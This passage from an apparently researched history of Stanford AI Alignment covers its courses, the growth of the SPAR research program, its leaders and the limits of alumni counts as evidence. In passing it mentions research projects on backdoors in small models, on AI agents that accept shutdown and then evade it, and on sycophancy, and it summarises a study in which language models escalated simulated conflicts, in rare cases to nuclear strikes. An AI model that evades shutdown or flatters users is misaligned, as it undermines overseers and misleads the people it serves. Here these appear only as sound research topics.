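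Reuel and Lamparth then taught a companion course, "Introduction to AI Governance", in winter 2025, with Edwards and the computer scientist Sanmi Koyejo as secondary instructors. Stanford University lists sessions on copyright, open and closed models, and regulation in the United States, the European Union and China. The last lecture covered arguments for and against the idea that AI poses an existential risk.

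There is no direct evidence that SAIA was responsible for all this. Stanford names Lamparth as the creator of CS 120, and Edwards told the Post that ChatGPT and the rapid release of AI models had convinced him there should be room to think about AI safety. The faculty already knew from the extinction class that students would enroll, though SAIA may have given them more evidence of it.

It is unclear whether CS 120 still runs. In late November 2026 its website still showed the 2025 schedule, and there is no public sign of a class that autumn. Lamparth is now a research fellow at the Hoover Institution, a policy institute at Stanford, and his university profile lists another course, "AI as Technology Accelerator", for spring 2026. He may have stopped teaching CS 120, or the website may be out of date. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Courses* lists the class in the spring quarter,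 but the class moved out of that quarter in 2024.

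## Research program, later leaders and alumni, 2023 to 2026

Under the July 2022 plan, core members were expected to do research while they were still students, but the plan included little about who would supervise them. During its first year, SAIA started the Supervised Program in Alignment Research (SPAR), in which outside mentors guided students through a project. Other people soon took over the program and greatly expanded it, and by spring 2026 it had more than 130 projects. SPAR is the clearest example of SAIA's influence outside Stanford.

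### How SPAR left Stanford

It is unclear how many students took part in SAIA's original program. The first version with public numbers ran at Berkeley in spring 2023. The Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students (2023), which shared a retreat with SAIA that spring, brought together 12 researchers and 38 participants for about a dozen projects. Its organizers thanked Mukobi and Aaron Scher for SAIA's materials, which they "drew heavily from, not least the program name". They also took inspiration from a similar program at Oxford.

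The Berkeley organizers had noticed the same gap that Mukobi saw at Stanford EA. Most campus groups offered an introductory reading group, but strong technical students who finished one had no standard next step. Several groups had tried small research programs but had run short of organizers and mentors. The Berkeley students thought one program for many universities would help with both shortages, because a single team could do the administration and mentors could choose from a larger pool of applicants.

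They also lowered the bar for mentors. SERI MATS, the training program that began under SAIA's sponsor, usually relied on well-established researchers. The Berkeley club was willing to use graduate students and people still in MATS, and MATS participants supervised four of the 11 projects it listed. Given the shortage of senior researchers, this was a sensible way to give students a first taste of research, though it is less clear that it would produce good research.

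The projects varied a lot. Marius Hobbhahn had students look for backdoors in small models. Leon Lang of the University of Amsterdam proposed a project on AI agents that learn to accept shutdown and then evade it. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic offered open-source software work instead of research, so that students could practice the engineering that research teams need.

In fall 2023 the Berkeley, Georgia Tech and Stanford groups ran SPAR together and opened it to students around the world. Gaurav Sett wrote in the announcement that the first wave of applications had 18 projects, most of them in alignment research. The organizers wanted more governance and engineering projects in the second wave.

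By summer 2024 the students had handed SPAR over. SPAR (2024) described its organizers as a small team outside the universities and accepted people who were not students. It listed "Stanford AI Safety" as one of the three groups that had started the program, almost certainly a mistake for SAIA. SPAR then moved permanently to Kairos, a new organization for people early in their AI safety careers.

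SPAR grew fastest after that. It had 46 projects in spring 2025 and more than 80 that fall. SPAR (2025) expected to accept over 200 people for the fall round, and Kairos reports that it had 309, in 55 countries. That is eight times as many participants as at Berkeley in 2023, with about four people per project instead of three. The spring 2026 round had more than 130 projects and included biosecurity for the first time. SPAR called it the largest round of any AI safety research fellowship to date.

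### How a project works

Mentors propose projects, and SPAR publishes a list of them. Undergraduates, graduate students and professionals apply to the projects that interest them. Some projects require particular skills, but SPAR does not require research experience and reports that many successful participants had none. Most mentors read applications as they arrive, so applying early helps. In the Berkeley version, mentors also decided how to interview applicants and how many to accept.

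Participants work remotely for 5 to 20 hours a week over a three-month round, or about 65 to 250 hours in total. The mentor supervises the team.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a researcher at MIT, proposed one of the projects on SPAR's spring 2026 list. His team would build a test of how well AI models work out what a user wants during a conversation, including when the user's aims change, and compare the models with people. A student could finish a useful part of this in three months and then show it to an employer.

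SPAR's organizers emphasize this last benefit. Kairos reports that participants' research has appeared at ICML and NeurIPS, two of the main machine learning conferences, and that some people got full-time job offers through the program. These are good results for part-time work, but mentors choose their own teams, so many of the people who did well may already have been strong candidates.

SPAR is still hard to get into despite its growth. Georgia Tech's organizers, who helped build it, wrote in 2025 that such programs quickly filled up with applicants. They had begun running local projects with their own professors as mentors. An organizer at the University of Chicago thought that even an impressive first-year student without research experience had a fairly low chance of getting in. SAIA had started SPAR for students who had finished a reading group, but some students at that stage would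 now struggle to get a place.

SAIA deserves credit for SPAR's name, its early materials and a share of the work in fall 2023. It probably deserves less credit for SPAR's later growth, which came after the program left the universities. Oxford had a similar program and other campuses had tried smaller ones, so something like SPAR might well have appeared without SAIA, though perhaps later.

### Who led SAIA?

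Mukobi is the only leader named in public sources. In an undated forum profile, apparently from the group's first months, Mukobi appears as co-president of SAIA and asks for advice on running it. The profile does not name the other co-president.

In *Empowering AI Governance*, a request for research funding for the 2023–24 school year, Mukobi wrote that he had founded SAIA and still led it. An April 2024 copy of his profile lists him as SAIA's president. By May, his own website mentioned SAIA only as something he had founded at Stanford, so he probably stepped down around the end of his master's degree. But profiles often go out of date, so the handover could have come earlier.

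The names of his successors have not been found. This is common for student clubs, whose officers change every year or two and seldom appear in the news. Without the names, it is hard to tell whether SAIA solved the problem of succession, which the plan's staffing estimate did not account for.

The funding request is also the best description of SAIA at its height. Mukobi listed three alignment classes, the supervised research program, discussion groups on safety and governance papers, hackathons, a retreat with other universities, a research symposium, social events and coworking. So the coworking sessions, which the plan had put at the center of the program, had survived in some form.

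While asking for money, Mukobi also wrote that SAIA had grown to "over 100 active core members". If each member had a half-hour meeting every week, as planned, 100 members would need 50 hours of meetings a week, which is more than the total hours four organizers were supposed to work. SAIA had probably either stopped meeting everyone so often or begun to use "core member" more loosely. The Washington Post reported that 100 students had completed the discussion courses, and some of them may also have been counted as core members.

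### SAIA in 2025 and 2026

SAIA's website was still online on 20 March 2026, when Longterm Wiki saved a copy of the introductory page, but there is little evidence of what the group was doing that year. The page seems to have changed little since the group started. The first article it recommended was a Vox piece from 2018, and it linked to the syllabus Mukobi had chosen as a default in 2022.

In June 2026 the EA Forum still listed Stanford AI Alignment with its mission statement but no details of current programs. Stanford Effective Altruism says in a December 2025 listing that it sometimes works with SAIA on AI safety events. This may not show that SAIA was active at that time, because clubs can leave such descriptions unchanged for years.

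SAIA therefore probably existed in some form through at least the first half of 2026. Its current size, courses and officers are unknown.

In 2025 Open Philanthropy handed its funding of campus AI safety organizers to Kairos, which replaced the fellowship the Post had written about with its own, Pathfinder. The Post had found AI safety groups on about 20 campuses in 2023. In fall 2025 Kairos counted 65 Pathfinder fellows at 51 universities. A student who wanted money to run SAIA today would probably apply to Kairos, which also runs SPAR.

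### Mukobi's move into governance research

Mukobi finished his bachelor's degree in June 2023 and stayed at Stanford for a one-year master's in computer science. By then he had been seriously involved in technical safety research for only about a year. His adviser was Mykel Kochenderfer of the Stanford Center for AI Safety, which Mukobi had once considered as a parent organization for SAIA.

Mukobi wanted to spend most of the master's year on technical AI governance, technical work that makes it easier to regulate advanced AI. For example, a government might want developers to test their models for dangerous abilities, but it can only enforce such a rule if reliable tests exist. He argued that many policy proposals were held up by technical problems like this, and that computer scientists could solve some of them. Anka Reuel, who later taught the governance course with Lamparth, was to be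 his mentor.

He asked for $40,680 to cover the year's tuition. He reduced the request to $10,000 and one funder offered half of that, but the page lists the project as unfunded. His case shows that leading an elite campus group did not always make it easy to find money. The page does not establish whether he ever held Open Philanthropy's fellowship.

Mukobi had led a project the previous summer on whether language models cooperate in a new version of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and conquest. He then worked with Reuel, Lamparth, Juan-Pablo Rivera, Chandler Smith and Jacquelyn Schneider on *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, a study of what might happen if governments let AI models make military and foreign-policy decisions.

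The researchers invented eight countries and had a language model make the decisions for all of them. On each turn, every country chose from a list of actions that ranged from diplomacy to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. Some games started in peace, and others with an invasion or a cyberattack. The researchers scored each action by how much it escalated the conflict.

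All five models escalated, even in games that began peacefully. The countries tended to build up arms against one another, and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The most erratic model was a version of GPT-4 without the training that turns a raw model into a safer assistant.

These results are good evidence that the models of 2023 were unfit to run a country's foreign policy unsupervised. They are weaker evidence about how the models would affect a real crisis, where officials could reject their advice. The models had only a short description to work from, and no real country would have given a model such complete control. The models are also several generations old, so the results don't measure how current systems would behave.

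The paper appeared at a NeurIPS workshop in 2023. By May 2024 Mukobi was a research fellow at RAND, the policy research institute, and about to start a doctorate at Berkeley with Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song. In the story the Anchorage Daily News reprinted, he had said he wanted to make Stanford a hub for AI safety, but that it lagged behind Berkeley, where younger professors studied alignment. In April 2025 his forum profile, under the name GabeM, listed him as a doctoral student and still offered advice on leading university groups.

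### Aaron Scher

The Berkeley organizers' thanks connect Scher to SAIA's research program, but no public statement of a formal role has turned up. According to MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher graduated from Pitzer College in 2022 with a degree in psychology, then spent a year learning about AI alignment and helping the field grow. Scher may have worked on SAIA's program during that year, as an organizer or adviser from outside Stanford.

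In summer 2023 Scher began independent alignment research with MATS. Scher, who had shared SPAR's early materials, later managed four of its teams, which worked on interpretability and on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. This resembled the hope, expressed in the 2022 plan, that people who moved on would return as mentors.

Scher joined MIRI's Technical Governance Team in July 2024 and studies international coordination on AI, especially verification, which is how countries that agreed to limit the development of powerful AI could check that the others were complying. Like Mukobi, Scher had moved from work on the models themselves toward the technical side of governing them.

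### Why a list of alumni is weak evidence

Neither career is a good test of SAIA's recruiting, though both are the kind it wanted to produce. Mukobi came to AI safety through the effective altruism club and founded SAIA himself. Running the group may have given him contacts and confidence, but he did not enter the field through its emails or reading groups. Scher had already finished college elsewhere. The plan's measure of success depended on students whom SAIA itself drew into the field, such as those who came for the free food and stayed, and none of them is publicly identifiable.

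A longer list would not solve this problem. In 2025 Georgia Tech's organizers estimated that fewer than 20% of the people who took their introductory reading program became engaged. The group had run 16 cohorts of six to eight students over the year, so perhaps 20 of about 110 stayed involved. But the organizers also estimated that over 90% of the group's organizers and engaged members had come through the program, so someone who looked only at those members would conclude that it was an excellent way to recruit people.

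Even the 20% would be the wrong measure of SAIA's effect, because it may include students who would have entered the field anyway. Suppose 100 students take a course and 20 of them later work in AI safety. The course changed 20 careers if none of them would have found the field without it, but only five if 15 would have, and the list of alumni would be the same either way. Students who choose to spend eight weeks reading about AI risk are more likely than most to have been interested already, so the number of careers changed is probably well below the number of alumni in the field.

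Georgia Tech's figures raise a further doubt about SAIA's count of 100 core members. If SAIA had kept students at the same rate, its first 100 completions would have produced fewer than 20 engaged members. Stanford students may have been more committed, and some core members could have skipped the courses, but it is hard to explain a fivefold difference with these possibilities.

Georgia Tech had over 160 applications for at most 128 places. A group with more applicants than places could choose among equally promising applicants by lottery and, two or three years later, ask everyone, including those it turned away, what they were doing. That would give a much better estimate of the group's effect than a list of successful graduates, though the estimate would still be rough with so few people.
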